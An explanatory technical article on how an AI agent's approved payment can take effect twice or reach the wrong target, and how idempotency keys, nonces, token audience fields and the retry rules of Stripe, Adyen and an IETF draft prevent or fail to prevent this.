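# Idempotency keys, nonces and the replay of approved agent requests

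## How can one approved request take effect twice or on the wrong target?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on other systems, for example by charging a card, sending an email or changing a database record. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so an operator may require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Each approval is a person's decision to allow a stated action once, unless they state a larger number. Sometimes the action then happens more often than the person allowed, or happens to something they never approved. Both can occur without an attacker or a mistake by the person. Much of the difficulty is older than language models. Birrell and Nelson wrote in 1984 about programs that call procedures on another computer. When such a call times out, the caller may be unable to tell whether the other computer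 did the work.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument on the example of a payment. A person approves one transfer of 500 dollars, say to settle a supplier's invoice. The agent sends the request to a payment service but receives no reply.

### From the approval to the payment and back

An approved payment passes through several pieces of software. When the person presses "approve", the agent's runtime records the decision, and in many designs an issuing service creates an approval token, a data object that the agent or its runtime presents as proof of the approval. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (pay) and its arguments (500 dollars, this supplier, this invoice). The harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, handles errors and keeps its state, turns that text into a request over HTTP,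 the protocol of the web, usually through a software library. The request crosses the network, perhaps through intermediary servers, and reaches the payment service, which checks the token, moves the money and writes a record. The reply then travels all the way back.

After a payment request leaves the agent's side, the harness cannot determine whether the payment happened until it receives a truthful reply. If no reply arrives, the outcome remains uncertain. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a gap between the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. They call a tool atomic only if its response faithfully reports the change from the state before the call to the state after it. They argue that most agent frameworks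 treat every tool as atomic, but a payment service reached over a network is not.

### Three states behind one timeout

A timeout means only that the client stopped waiting. At least three situations cause it, and the right next step depends on which one occurred.

| What happened to the payment | If the agent sends it again | If the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | The supplier gets 500 dollars, as approved | The invoice stays unpaid |
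| It ran, and the reply got lost (a lost acknowledgement) | The supplier gets 1,000 dollars | The supplier gets 500 dollars, but the agent may report a failure |
| It is still running and will take effect later (a late commit) | The supplier gets 1,000 dollars once both requests finish | The supplier gets 500 dollars, some time after the agent stopped looking |

No fixed rule for timeouts gives the right result in every row. Always resending pays the invoice twice in two of the three cases, and always giving up leaves it unpaid in the other. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such states observation-equivalent, meaning that the response is equally likely under each of them and that anything the agent reads back before the payment becomes visible looks the same. The agent therefore cannot base its next step on the true state. It can gather evidence by querying the service,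 waiting or asking a person, or it can pick a step that is safe whichever state holds.

If a payment ran but the reply was lost, the client can find this out by querying the service for the payment (a read-back), provided that the service's records are up to date. Some services show a new record only after a delay, so a query made too early finds nothing even though the money has gone. A payment still in progress is worse, because the query correctly finds nothing and the payment goes through afterwards. Li proves that checking alone cannot rule out a second payment in that case unless the client knows how long a request can stay in progress.

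An error message does not always show whether a request took effect. According to *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, an invalid API key produces an error before execution begins, so the charge cannot have gone through. A reply with status code 500, the general code for a server fault, leaves the outcome unknown because the operation may have had effects before the fault. Restoring a broken connection lets the client reach the service again but gives it no information about the earlier request.

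Li adds two more hidden states that matter for larger jobs: a batch of ten invoices can stop after five, and a service can execute one request twice. He counts any execution beyond the intended number as a duplicate, even if somebody later reverses it. This is sensible because the person approved only one payment, and a refund does not undo an overdraft that the second payment caused.

### The terms

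Three terms describe how often an action takes effect. At-most-once execution means that it happens once or not at all. For example, the harness sends the payment once and never retries, so the supplier might get nothing. At-least-once execution means that it happens one or more times. For example, the harness resends the payment until it gets a reply, so the supplier might get 1,000 dollars instead of 500. Exactly-once execution, which the person's approval calls for, means that the supplier gets a single payment of 500 dollars, whatever goes wrong.

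An operation is idempotent if repeating it leaves the same result as carrying it out once. "Mark this invoice as paid" is idempotent, but "send 500 dollars" is not. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists GET (read), PUT (replace) and DELETE among the idempotent HTTP methods, and POST, usually used to create something new, among those that are not. It gives the example of a POST request that times out, leaving the client unsure whether it can safely try again.

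Their draft would standardise a remedy, the idempotency key, which is an identifier that the client generates and sends with every attempt at one intended action so that the service can recognise a repeat. The agent's runtime might attach the same long random string to both attempts at the invoice payment. A service that honours keys, as Stripe's does, then makes no second payment.

Replay is the reuse of a message, token or approval that has already served its purpose, whether by accident or by an attacker. For example, somebody could copy the agent's payment request from a log file and send it again. A service can refuse such copies by requiring a nonce, a value it accepts only once. If a request carries the nonce 83114, the service stores that value and rejects any later request that contains it.

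An idempotency key and a nonce are easy to confuse because both may be random strings that a service remembers. When a message repeats a key, the service returns the outcome of the original payment, which is what an agent needs if it lost the first reply. The service refuses a message that repeats a nonce, so the agent can infer only that the service has seen the message before. The payment may still have failed halfway.

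A token can include an audience restriction, which specifies the service that may accept it. If an approval token names the payment service, the payroll service has to reject it. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the standard for a widely used signed token format, defines an "aud" field for this purpose and requires any recipient not named in it to reject the token. It also defines "jti", a unique identifier for the token, which a service can use to detect a replay. Both fields are optional, so a token can be valid under the standard without either.

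### Which layers can repeat the request

At least five separate components can send the payment again, several of them without the model's involvement, so "the agent retried" can be a misleading description.

The lowest layer at which a request can be duplicated is the transport. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), an expired draft, describes techniques that save time by putting a request in the first packet of a new connection. The network software may resend that packet if it appears lost, or an attacker may record it and send a copy, and the program that made the request might have no sign of either. Message queues that guarantee at-least-once delivery can also deliver a request twice, which Li calls redelivery. This is hard for an agent to notice because it receives an ordinary success message even when a payment went out twice.

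An HTTP client or software library can also repeat a request. The HTTP rules that Nottingham quotes forbid a client from automatically resending a POST unless it has some means of knowing that a repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. Nottingham found that implementations applied these rules inconsistently and concluded that web applications cannot treat them as a guarantee. On GitHub, a user named F7502 reported that the HTTP library Resty was retrying every kind of request by default, and that a repeated POST had caused problems in a live system. Stripe's libraries can also retry automatically, but they can generate an idempotency key to send with the attempts.

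The harness may have its own retry rule, which catches the timeout and reruns the whole tool call before the model receives any error. The underlying library treats the rerun as a new call, so if it generates a fresh key for each call, the same payment gets a second key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose retries span separate library calls or a program restart to generate one key for the operation, save it, and supply it with every attempt.

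A crash can also cause a repeat, without anyone deciding to retry. Suppose the runtime saves its progress, sends the payment, and crashes before it can save again. When it restarts, the last saved state still lists the payment as a step to do, so the runtime sends it again.

Finally, the model can issue the call again. For example, it may respond to a "request timed out" result by making a second payment call. It may also hand the task to another agent, which might have no record of the first attempt.

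A person can also cause a repeat by pressing "approve" twice on a slow page. Nottingham treats such user retries as a separate category. In an approval system, they are harder to interpret than automatic retries because the second press might be impatience or a second decision.

Retries at these layers multiply. Li's study includes a retry layer modelled on common client defaults, which retries a failed call up to three times, for a total of four attempts. If the harness also runs each failed call twice, and the model issues the call twice, one approval can produce 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 payment requests.

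### Why an agent differs from an ordinary client

When an ordinary payment program retries, it usually resends the same bytes from memory, but a model writes the call again and may change it. The first call might give the amount as "500" and the note as "Invoice 1042", while the second gives "500.00" and "Invoice 1042, second attempt", or uses a different tool that also moves money. A service that compares the text of the two requests would not match them. The model may also change the idempotency key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end, so that the service treats the retry as a new payment.

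Repeats therefore have to be recognised by their meaning. Xu and colleagues require a translation step, specific to each tool, that gives calls with the same effect one identity and keeps calls separate if they differ in a way that matters for security. If this step is too strict, the reworded payment is treated as new. A step that is too loose could merge two separate 500-dollar invoices from the same supplier, leaving one unpaid.

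Retrying failed steps makes agents more useful, but it also adds to the risk of duplicate actions. Developers have built methods that let a model reflect on a failed step and try again differently, which helps when the failure came from a bad plan or a wrong argument. Mansoor and colleagues point out that these methods don't help when a step has succeeded without the agent seeing it, because trying again only duplicates the step. A model with the right tools can instead look up the account, wait or ask the person, even if no programmer foresaw the particular error, but whether it does so has to be measured.

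### Four ways for the approval to go wrong

The simplest failure is an accidental repeat. Some layer sends an approved payment request again after a lost reply, a crash or a double delivery, and the service executes both. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because all the parties are honest and their credentials are valid. The service needs a way to recognise the second request as a repeat of the first.

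A copied token lets someone or something other than the intended sender present the proof of approval. The token may have leaked through a log, or an agent may have passed it to a helper. Xu and colleagues include the case where one program uses an authorization bound to another. They also include a race in which two programs check at the same moment whether an authorization is unused, both find that it is, and both proceed. Marking a token as used prevents this race only if the check and the marking happen in a single step.

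A token can also be used on the wrong target, meaning the wrong service or the wrong account, record or payee within it. For example, the payroll service might accept a token meant for the payment service because both trust the same issuer. Or the payment service might accept the right token but pay 500 dollars to a different supplier, because the token proves that the person approved a payment but doesn't specify who receives it. Naming the intended service in the token lets the payroll service reject it, but doesn't prevent the payment to the wrong supplier.

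A request can also take effect twice if the issuer grants a new token for an approval that has already been used. For example, a payment succeeds but the reply is lost, so the agent asks for authorization again. The issuer has recorded that the old token was used, but not that the person's single approval was used with it, so it issues a new token. Because this token is valid and unused, the payment service accepts it and pays the supplier a second time. Xu and colleagues call this reuse of an approval under a new token semantic replay.

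## How does an idempotency key stop a payment from being made twice?

An idempotency key is a string that protects against accidentally repeating a request. Whether it stops the supplier from being paid 500 dollars twice depends on how the service records the keys it has received. Services differ in how long they keep that record, which failures they store in it and whose requests they check against it.

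### The algorithm inside the service

Suppose the harness asks the service to pay 500 dollars for invoice 1042 and attaches the key K. A service that handles keys carefully goes through these steps:

1. The service reads the key and the parameters (amount, payee, invoice number). It joins the key to the identity of the account that sent it, so that two customers who happen to pick the same string do not collide.
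2. It inserts a row for that pair into a database table, with the status "in progress" and a fingerprint of the parameters, a short value computed from them that changes if they change. The table has a unique constraint, a rule that makes the database reject a second row for the same pair.
3. If the database accepts the row, no earlier request on record used this key, and the service makes the payment.
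4. The service writes its reply into the row and changes the status to "finished".
5. It sends the reply to the harness.

If the database rejects the row, the service makes no payment and reads the existing row. If the fingerprint in that row differs from the new request's, the client has reused the key for something else, so the service returns an error. If the first request is still in progress, the service tells the client to wait. If it has finished, the service returns the stored reply.

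The insert has to be a single step, for the same reason that marking a token as used does. Suppose the service instead looked for K first and added a row only if it found none. If two copies of the request arrived a few milliseconds apart, it could find no row for either and make the payment twice. With a unique constraint, the database accepts one insert and rejects the other, however close together they arrive.

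Some services leave this gap open. The documentation of dzbuild, a small web service, warns that the service stores a response only after the first request has finished, so two simultaneous duplicates can both execute. Such a service handles a lost acknowledgement correctly, because the first payment is already recorded when the repeat arrives. But it can pay twice on a late commit, where the harness stops waiting and resends the request while the first payment is still running.

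A crash after the payment but before the service stores the reply causes a different problem. If the money moves between two balances in the service's own database, the service can put the transfer and the stored reply into one transaction, so that the database makes both changes or neither. After such a crash neither change remains, and a retry can safely start over. A small drawback is that in many databases a second request with the same key has to wait until the first transaction ends. A service that wants to answer "still in progress" at once must therefore save a row for the key separately before it starts the payment.

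For most payments, however, the service has to instruct a bank or a card network, and rolling back its own database can't recall an instruction that a bank has accepted. If the service crashes after sending the instruction, the row still has the status "in progress" and the money may or may not have moved. If the service deletes old unfinished rows, a client's retry could pay the supplier a second time. If it keeps them, every retry gets the same "wait" and the invoice might stay unpaid. Like the agent, the service is now a client that sent a request and got no reply, so it has to find out from the bank what happened or resend the instruction with a key that the bank honours.

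### Stripe's rules

Stripe has two versions of its API, v1 and v2, and most operations, including card charges, are still in v1. Every v1 POST request accepts an idempotency key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* allows keys of up to 255 characters and suggests a version 4 UUID, a standard kind of long random identifier. It advises against putting personal data, such as an email address, in the key.

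Once an operation begins to execute under v1, Stripe saves the status code and body of the reply and returns them for later requests with the same key. Stripe marks these repeated replies with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true", so a harness can tell a stored reply from a new one. If a later request uses the same key with different parameters, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe also stores failures if execution had begun. If a payment failed because the account lacked funds, the same key would return the same refusal even after somebody had topped up the account. Stripe stores nothing when a request fails before execution, such as for invalid parameters, an invalid API key, a rate limit or a clash with another request running at the same time. The harness can repeat those requests with the same key once it has dealt with the cause. For a clash, which Stripe reports with status code 409,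 Stripe advises waiting and resending the same key and parameters, since a new key could start a second operation.

An agent that receives a 500 error does not know whether the payment went through, and it cannot find out by retrying with the same key. Under v1, Stripe returns the same stored 500 for as long as it keeps the key, even if its staff or software later complete the payment. Stripe tells developers to retrieve the payment object, look at the request in the Dashboard (Stripe's web console) and watch for webhooks, which are messages Stripe sends to the developer's server when an event occurs. It also suggests adding the developer's own identifier, such as an invoice number, to the payment's metadata, so that the developer can match a payment that appears later to its approval. Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident but does not guarantee that it will resolve all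 of them.

Stripe keeps v1 keys for at least 24 hours and may delete them after that. If a client sends a deleted key, Stripe treats the request as new. A harness that keeps retrying a stored 500 on a slow schedule could get no sign that the key was deleted, and a retry on the second day might make a payment. This is why Stripe limits retries to the first 24 hours. If the outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe says not to retry with either the old key or a new one, and to contact its support staff if the records don't show what happened.

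Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a different treatment of failure. If the first request succeeded, a repeat changes nothing and returns an updated response. If it failed completely or partway, Stripe reruns the failed work and returns the new result. If it can no longer do so, it returns an error with the reason. Stripe treats two requests as the same if they use the same key for the same API, within the same account or sandbox (a test environment), no more than 30 days apart. Version 2 also covers DELETE requests, and Stripe generates a UUID if the client sends no key. Two requests without keys would presumably get different UUIDs, so a generated UUID can't link a retry to the original request unless the client reuses it.

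For an agent, the v2 behaviour is mostly an improvement, since a retry can finish the job instead of returning an old error. But it also means that a failed payment can still go through for a month. Suppose the invoice payment fails on the 1st, and the person gives up and pays the supplier by bank transfer on the 2nd. If a forgotten job in the harness resends the request on the 20th, Stripe may complete it, and the supplier will have been paid twice, for a total of 1,000 dollars. This can happen because the key's lifetime is unrelated to how long the person meant the approval to last.

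Version 2 also makes it easier to overlook a recent payment, because its lists are eventually consistent by default, meaning a new record can take a while to appear. Stripe describes the top-level lists in version 1 as immediately consistent.

### Adyen's rules

Adyen, a Dutch payment company, uses the same header. According to Adyen's *API idempotency*, keys can have at most 64 characters, so a longer key that works at Stripe may be invalid at Adyen. Keys remain valid for at least seven days after they are first submitted.

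| | Stripe API v1 | Stripe API v2 | Adyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a repeat is recognised | At least 24 hours | 30 days | At least 7 days |
| Where the key has to be unique | Within the account | Within one API and one account or sandbox | Within the company account, with no check across regions |
| Repeat after a success | The stored reply | An updated reply, with no new changes | The first reply |
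| Repeat after a failure during execution | The stored error | Stripe runs the failed work again | Safe only if the error carries a "transient" marker |

Adyen checks a key against the whole company account, which can include many shops and API credentials. This catches a repeat that comes from a different credential, for example because one agent handed the task to another with its own login. But anybody with a credential in the company account who sends a key that somebody else has used can get the response to that other request. Adyen therefore recommends random keys, which nobody can guess. It adds that lowering a credential's access level doesn't stop its holder from retrieving past responses with keys they already know. Old keys in an agent's log file can therefore expose past responses to anyone who reads the file and has a credential in the account.

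The check works only within one regional endpoint. If a harness sends the invoice payment to a European endpoint, times out, and fails over to an American one, the second region has no record of the key. It can then pay the supplier again, even though the harness kept the same key, as is usually advised.

When two requests with the same key arrive at the same time, Adyen processes one and may answer the other with a transient error, meaning the failed attempt had no side effects. That reply carries the header "transient-error: true", and the client may retry later with the same key. If the header is missing or false, Adyen says not to retry. A duplicate that arrives before the first request finishes can also get error code 704, "request already processed or in progress". If that error comes without "transient-error: true", the harness has to learn the outcome another way, such as from a webhook.

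If Adyen's store of idempotency keys fails, the service returns error code 703 and performs no payment. During a long outage, merchants can either pause and retry later or leave out the key and accept processing without protection. A shop with customers at the till might reasonably leave out the key, but an agent acting on one approval shouldn't, because it may have sent the first attempt just before the outage began and could then make the payment twice.

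Some of Adyen's protection against duplicates doesn't depend on keys. A merchant can't capture (collect) more than the amount the customer's bank authorised, and by default can't refund more than it captured. A duplicated full refund therefore fails even if every attempt has a different key. These limits apply to changes to an existing payment, so they don't stop a repeated request from creating a second payment.

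### The invoice from Friday to Monday

The difference in retention is easiest to see over a weekend. On Friday at 16:00, the harness sends the approved payment to Stripe's v1 interface with key K. Stripe pays the supplier, but its reply gets lost.

At 16:00:30 the harness resends the request with K and the same parameters. Stripe finds the key and returns the stored success message with the replay marker. The supplier has 500 dollars, and the agent can report the payment as done. If the first request had still been running, Stripe would have returned a 409, and the harness would have needed to wait and send the same request again.

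Suppose this second reply is lost too. At 16:10 the model rereads the invoice, notices a delivery charge and resends the request with K and an amount of 520 dollars. Stripe compares the parameters, finds a mismatch and returns an error without paying. But the model may read the error as a failed payment and retry with a new key, and then Stripe would pay 520 dollars on top of the original 500. Stripe tells developers to check that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running before they change a parameter and use a new key. The model also has reason to stop because the person approved 500 dollars and never saw the new amount.

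The agent reports a failure. On Monday at 9:00, 65 hours after the first attempt, the person sees an unpaid invoice in the accounting software and tells the agent to try that payment again. Stripe has been free to delete K since Saturday at 16:00 and may or may not have done so. Repeating the request with K returns Friday's success message if Stripe still has the key, but pays the supplier a second time if it doesn't. A new key would cause a second payment in either case. The safe course is to look for Friday's payment first, using the invoice number in the metadata.

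At Adyen the same instruction would have been harmless if the harness kept to one region, because K would have remained valid until at least 16:00 on the following Friday. For a v2 operation at Stripe, K would have remained valid for 30 days. A harness that works with both companies therefore has to store the time of the first attempt with the key, and have each service's retention rule, to determine whether repeating a request is safe. The person probably meant "make sure the supplier gets paid", which the original approval for one payment still covers, but a harness could easily treat the message as a new task and generate a new key.

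### The IETF draft

A draft by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would give the header one meaning across services. Version 07, published in October 2025, expired on 18 April 2026 because an Internet-Draft lasts for six months at most. Jena and colleagues published version 08 on 22 October 2026, and it runs until 25 April 2027. It is an active draft of the IETF's HTTP API working group but not yet a standard, and the IETF says to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

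Under the draft, a client should send a unique key and must not reuse it with different content. A service must publish its rules for keys, including when they expire, but the draft sets no minimum retention. Comparing parameters is optional, and a service that does so may fingerprint the whole request or only selected fields. The choice matters for agents because a model may reword a call when repeating it. If the fingerprint covers the whole request, a changed note such as "second attempt" produces an error. If it covers only the amount, payee and invoice number, the service recognises the repeat and returns the first reply. Both outcomes avoid a second payment, so rewording is much less dangerous when the key stays the same.

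Jena and colleagues assign status codes to three situations:

- 400 if an operation requires a key and the request has none.
- 422 if the client reuses a key with different content.
- 409 if the first request with that key is still running.

The client has to correct the request after a 400 or a 422 but can resend it unchanged after a 409. For all other errors, the draft refers clients to the service's documentation. It therefore would not standardise how clients handle the hardest case in the invoice example, a 500 that leaves the payment's outcome unknown.

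"The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field" has also loosened its rule for ordinary repeats. The July 2023 version (Jena and colleagues) said that the service should return the result of the earlier operation, "success or an error", and must answer a concurrent repeat with a conflict error. Version 08 asks for a response consistent with the request "being completed according to the user's intent", and it recommends the conflict error but no longer requires it. The old wording matches Stripe's v1, which replays stored errors, while the new wording leaves more room for v2, which finishes the failed work. The list of changes says the new text is still open for discussion, so a harness can't yet rely on one meaning.

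The draft also lists existing implementations, but notes that nobody has verified the entries. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay use a header called Idempotency-Key, PayPal uses PayPal-Request-Id, and the British Open Banking standard uses x-idempotency-key. Square puts the key in the body of the request. A harness that sends an Idempotency-Key header with every request would probably get no protection from services that look for the key elsewhere.

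### Does the Agentic Commerce Protocol require a key?

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes the protocol as an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created so that AI agents can complete purchases for buyers. When somebody shops through ChatGPT, OpenAI's software sends requests to the merchant's server to create, update and complete a checkout session. The merchant therefore has to store the idempotency keys.

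OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* lists Idempotency-Key among the headers OpenAI sends on calls to every endpoint, and it tells merchants to enforce idempotency and support safe retries. The March 2026 version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's own *Checkout* reference required three headers (authorization, content type and API version) but made the idempotency key optional, so an agent from another company could omit it and still comply. In its implementation of the protocol's payment step, Adyen also marks those three headers as required, but not the key. A newer version of the specification is dated 17 April 2026, and developers should check whether it makes the key mandatory.

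OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* requires merchants who want to sell through ChatGPT to complete and document a set of tests before launch. The merchant must repeat the create and complete calls with the same key and show that the result is the same. The merchant must then show that changing the parameters produces an "idempotency_conflict" error with status code 409.

OpenAI's tests use the 409 status code differently from the IETF draft. In the draft, a 409 means that the first request is still running and the client should resend the same request later, while a 422 means that the key was reused with a different request. In OpenAI's tests, a 409 means there is such a mismatch, which resending can't fix. A harness that reads only the code would wait and retry when it should stop and check what changed, so it has to read the error's name as well.

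The checkout session also guards against repeat payments. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol reference, a merchant returns a 409 error if an agent tries to complete a session that is already complete or cancelled. The merchant checks the state of the order, so this works even if the agent has lost its key and generated a new one, but not if the agent starts a new session for the same goods.

### What a key leaves open

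The service identifies the caller from the API credential or signature, so an idempotency key alone doesn't grant access. But a guessable key can expose data to callers who do have access, as in Adyen's company accounts. Jena and colleagues warn of the same leak between different clients of a service. They recommend that services look up stored responses using both the key and client attributes that only the service knows.

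A narrower lookup can miss a retry. dzbuild ties each key to the API credential that sent it and treats the same key under a different credential as new. This prevents one caller from reading another's responses. But if an operator replaces the agent's credential between the first attempt and the retry, or a second agent takes over the task with its own credential, the service would execute the request again.

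An idempotency key also doesn't prove that anyone approved the payment. The harness or the model can generate any number of keys, and the service treats each new one as a new operation. A service that handles keys correctly will therefore pay 500 dollars ten times if it receives ten different keys, whether the person approved ten payments, one or none. If the first request names the wrong supplier, the service will still pay that supplier, and the key will only prevent retries from repeating the payment.

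Limits on what an agent may spend have to be set separately from the idempotency key. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* attaches a separate allowance object to each payment token. The allowance restricts the token to a single use with one merchant in one checkout session, and sets a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. The request that creates the token also carries an idempotency key, but that key only keeps a retry from creating a second token.

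An idempotency key has no effect if the service ignores it, and support can vary between operations of a single service. Bakkt, a digital-asset company, introduced keys for selected operations only, and a request without the header has no protection against duplication (*Optional Idempotency-Key on POST and PUT*, 2026). Spree Commerce, which makes software for online shops, ignores the key when a guest creates a shopping cart, because the guest does not yet have an identity to link it to. At worst, a retry there creates an extra empty cart.

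A service can require a key without using it to prevent duplicates. dzbuild requires the header for sign-ups and events but never stores the responses, so it has no stored response to return when a client repeats one of those requests. It also doesn't store responses to requests that create API credentials, because they contain a secret that it shows only once, so a retry can create a second credential. dzbuild tells clients in its documentation to check the list of existing credentials before retrying.

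Some services are making keys compulsory. Shopify requires its equivalent for 17 inventory and refund operations from version 2026-04 of its interface. Five inventory operations must also include the expected stock level, although a client can opt out by sending an empty value. This check can catch errors that a key misses. If a model repeats "reduce the stock from 10 to 9" with a new key, the service can refuse the change because the stock is already at 9.

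A harness often can't tell from a normal success message whether the service used the key. Adyen returns the key in a response header and tells clients to check for it there. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol the merchant also returns the key, but a merchant's software could copy it into the response without storing it. Sending the same request twice in a test environment and counting the payments gives better evidence. OpenAI asks merchants to run a similar test before launch. This test covers only a quick repeat, so it wouldn't reveal whether the service deletes the key before a retry days later.

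## Can a client alone guarantee that an action happens exactly once?

Some services ignore idempotency keys or don't offer them. With these services, the agent and its harness can't in general prevent a second payment by checking carefully. The reason is related to the two generals problem, a puzzle from the 1970s.

### The two generals

Two generals are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but he won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. If the first general acknowledges it, he again doesn't know whether his message arrived.

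No number of messages solves the two generals' problem. Suppose a plan led both generals to attack after a fixed exchange of messages. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. If the enemy had captured it, the other general would still have to attack, or the sender would attack alone. The plan must therefore work without that message. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the generals attack without having communicated at all. This contradicts the puzzle's assumption that they start with no plan to attack.

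Halpern and Moses generalised the result in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that the generals need common knowledge to attack, and that a group can't gain it over a channel that may lose messages. *Common knowledge revisited* therefore concludes that neither general ever attacks under any correct plan.

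Exactly-once payment may still be possible, because it doesn't require the agent and the service to act at the same moment. The service can move the money without being sure that its reply will arrive, as long as it pays only once and the agent eventually finds out. Halpern and Moses show that parties can often achieve these weaker kinds of coordination, in which they act eventually or within a fixed time.

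Two parts of the puzzle do apply to payments. If the network never delivers anything, the supplier gets nothing, so any guarantee has to assume that some attempt eventually gets through. The service also can't tell whether the agent received its last reply, so it is hard to decide when to delete the record of a key. The agent could send a receipt, but the network can lose that too.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

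Li compares two cases to prove that checking alone can't rule out a second payment. In both, the agent sends the payment without a key and gets a timeout. In the first, the payment never runs, and in the second, it runs after a delay. A policy is any rule that uses what the agent has seen so far to pick its next step, such as querying the service, waiting or resending.

Suppose the policy always gets the invoice paid within a time T of the timeout if the original request never ran. It can only do this by sending the payment again, so in the first world it resends by time T. In the second world, every query returns the same answer as in the first until the delayed payment becomes visible, so the same policy also resends. The original then goes through as well, and the invoice is paid twice. Li states this result for any delay longer than T + λ, where λ is the read-back lag, the time a completed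 payment takes to appear in the service's records.

For example, let T be 10 minutes, the lag λ 2 minutes and the delay 15 minutes, which is longer than T + λ = 12. The request times out at 10:00. The agent looks for the payment at 10:03, 10:06 and 10:09, correctly finds nothing, and resends by 10:10 at the latest. The service pays the supplier 500 dollars. At 10:15 it also executes the original request, bringing the total to 1,000 dollars. That second payment appears in the records at 10:17. The proof holds under a weaker condition than Li's. The service pays twice whenever the agent resends before the original payment is visible, so with a 2-minute lag any delay over 8 minutes would have been enough.

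The proof holds however the policy chooses its steps, so it applies to more capable models too. Randomness doesn't help either, because a policy that resends half the time would leave the invoice unpaid half the time in the first world and pay it twice half the time in the second.

If the client never resends a payment request, the invoice may go unpaid. It could also be paid twice, because the network may deliver a single request twice.

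### What a key adds and what it assumes

In Li's second proposition, the client attaches a key to the first request and repeats the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The action then happens exactly once if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and any copy that the network made, so at most one takes effect. The client keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one copy takes effect. In the example, the agent resends at 10:10 with the original key, without needing to know what happened to the first request, and the service pays the supplier. When the service gets to the delayed original at 10:15, it finds the key on record and doesn't pay again.

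The client can't enforce most of these conditions. The service has to honour the key for every copy, even when two copies overlap, which dzbuild doesn't do. The client must also attach the key to the first attempt, because a key that appears only on the retry can't identify the original.

The service also has to keep the key for as long as the client may retry. Li's proposition sets no time limit, but real services delete old records. Apache's *rpc retry and failover*, a design document for the Kudu database, describes how this can cause a second execution. Kudu deletes its records of finished requests after 10 minutes by default. Suppose a user sets a timeout of 20 minutes, the request succeeds, and the network cuts the client off for 12 minutes before the reply arrives. The client is still retrying when the connection returns, but the record is gone, so the server may execute the request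 again. The designers considered this too unlikely to justify a more complex mechanism. A client can avoid the second execution by giving up before the record expires, but then it is no longer repeating "until acknowledged" and may never receive the outcome.

Batches need the third condition. If the agent submits ten invoices under one key and the service stops after five, the repeat has to begin with the sixth. A service that starts over pays the first five twice, and one that only returns the stored error leaves the last five unpaid. If the documentation doesn't explain how batches resume, the harness can avoid the problem by sending each invoice separately with its own key.

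### When is a retry justified?

A harness needs a test that it can apply when a request times out. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, provide one. They allow a retry in two situations:

- A valid key protects it. The retry must repeat the same operation and content with the original key, within the scope and retention period that the service promises.
- Every state compatible with the evidence is final and free of effect. In other words, the original request has ended, it changed nothing, and it can't take effect later.

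They write the rule as a formula, where a is the proposed retry, o is what the client has observed, c is what the service promises, and W(o, c) is the set of states compatible with both:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and".

If the agent searches for the payment after a timeout and finds nothing, the request may have ended without running, may still be in progress, or may have produced a payment that isn't visible yet. Retrying without a key is safe only in the first case, so the search doesn't justify a retry. A better lookup would justify one if it listed payments in progress separately and reported "not executed" only when the request could no longer run. An error that Stripe returns before execution begins would also be sufficient.

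Applied to the invoice, the scoring that Liu and colleagues use gives these totals for the supplier:

| Next step | The original never ran | It is still in progress | It finished but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 500 dollars | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Resend with a different key | 500 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Report the outcome as unknown | Nothing | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |
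| Report the payment as done | Nothing | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |

The last two rows have the same totals, but a person who reads "unknown" has a reason to check. In the second row, the agent gets the right total if the original never ran. Liu and colleagues still count that retry as unsupported, because the agent had the same evidence in all three columns and would have paid twice in the other two.

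Liu and colleagues also cover contradictory evidence. If no state fits both the observation and the service's promises, "every compatible state is harmless" is trivially true, and the formula, read literally, would permit a retry. They therefore require at least one compatible state, and a client that finds none has to treat the evidence as faulty.

### What "exactly once" means in systems that claim it

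Some storage and messaging systems offer exactly-once execution even though their networks lose and repeat messages. A request may still arrive several times, but the receiver lets only one copy take effect. For example, it can replace the instruction "withdraw 500 dollars" with "carry out withdrawal 1042 unless the records already contain it".

Guarantees of exactly-once delivery have a limited scope. TCP, which carries much of the web's traffic, delivers each byte once and in order, but only while a connection lasts. If the harness reconnects and sends the payment request again, TCP treats it as new data.

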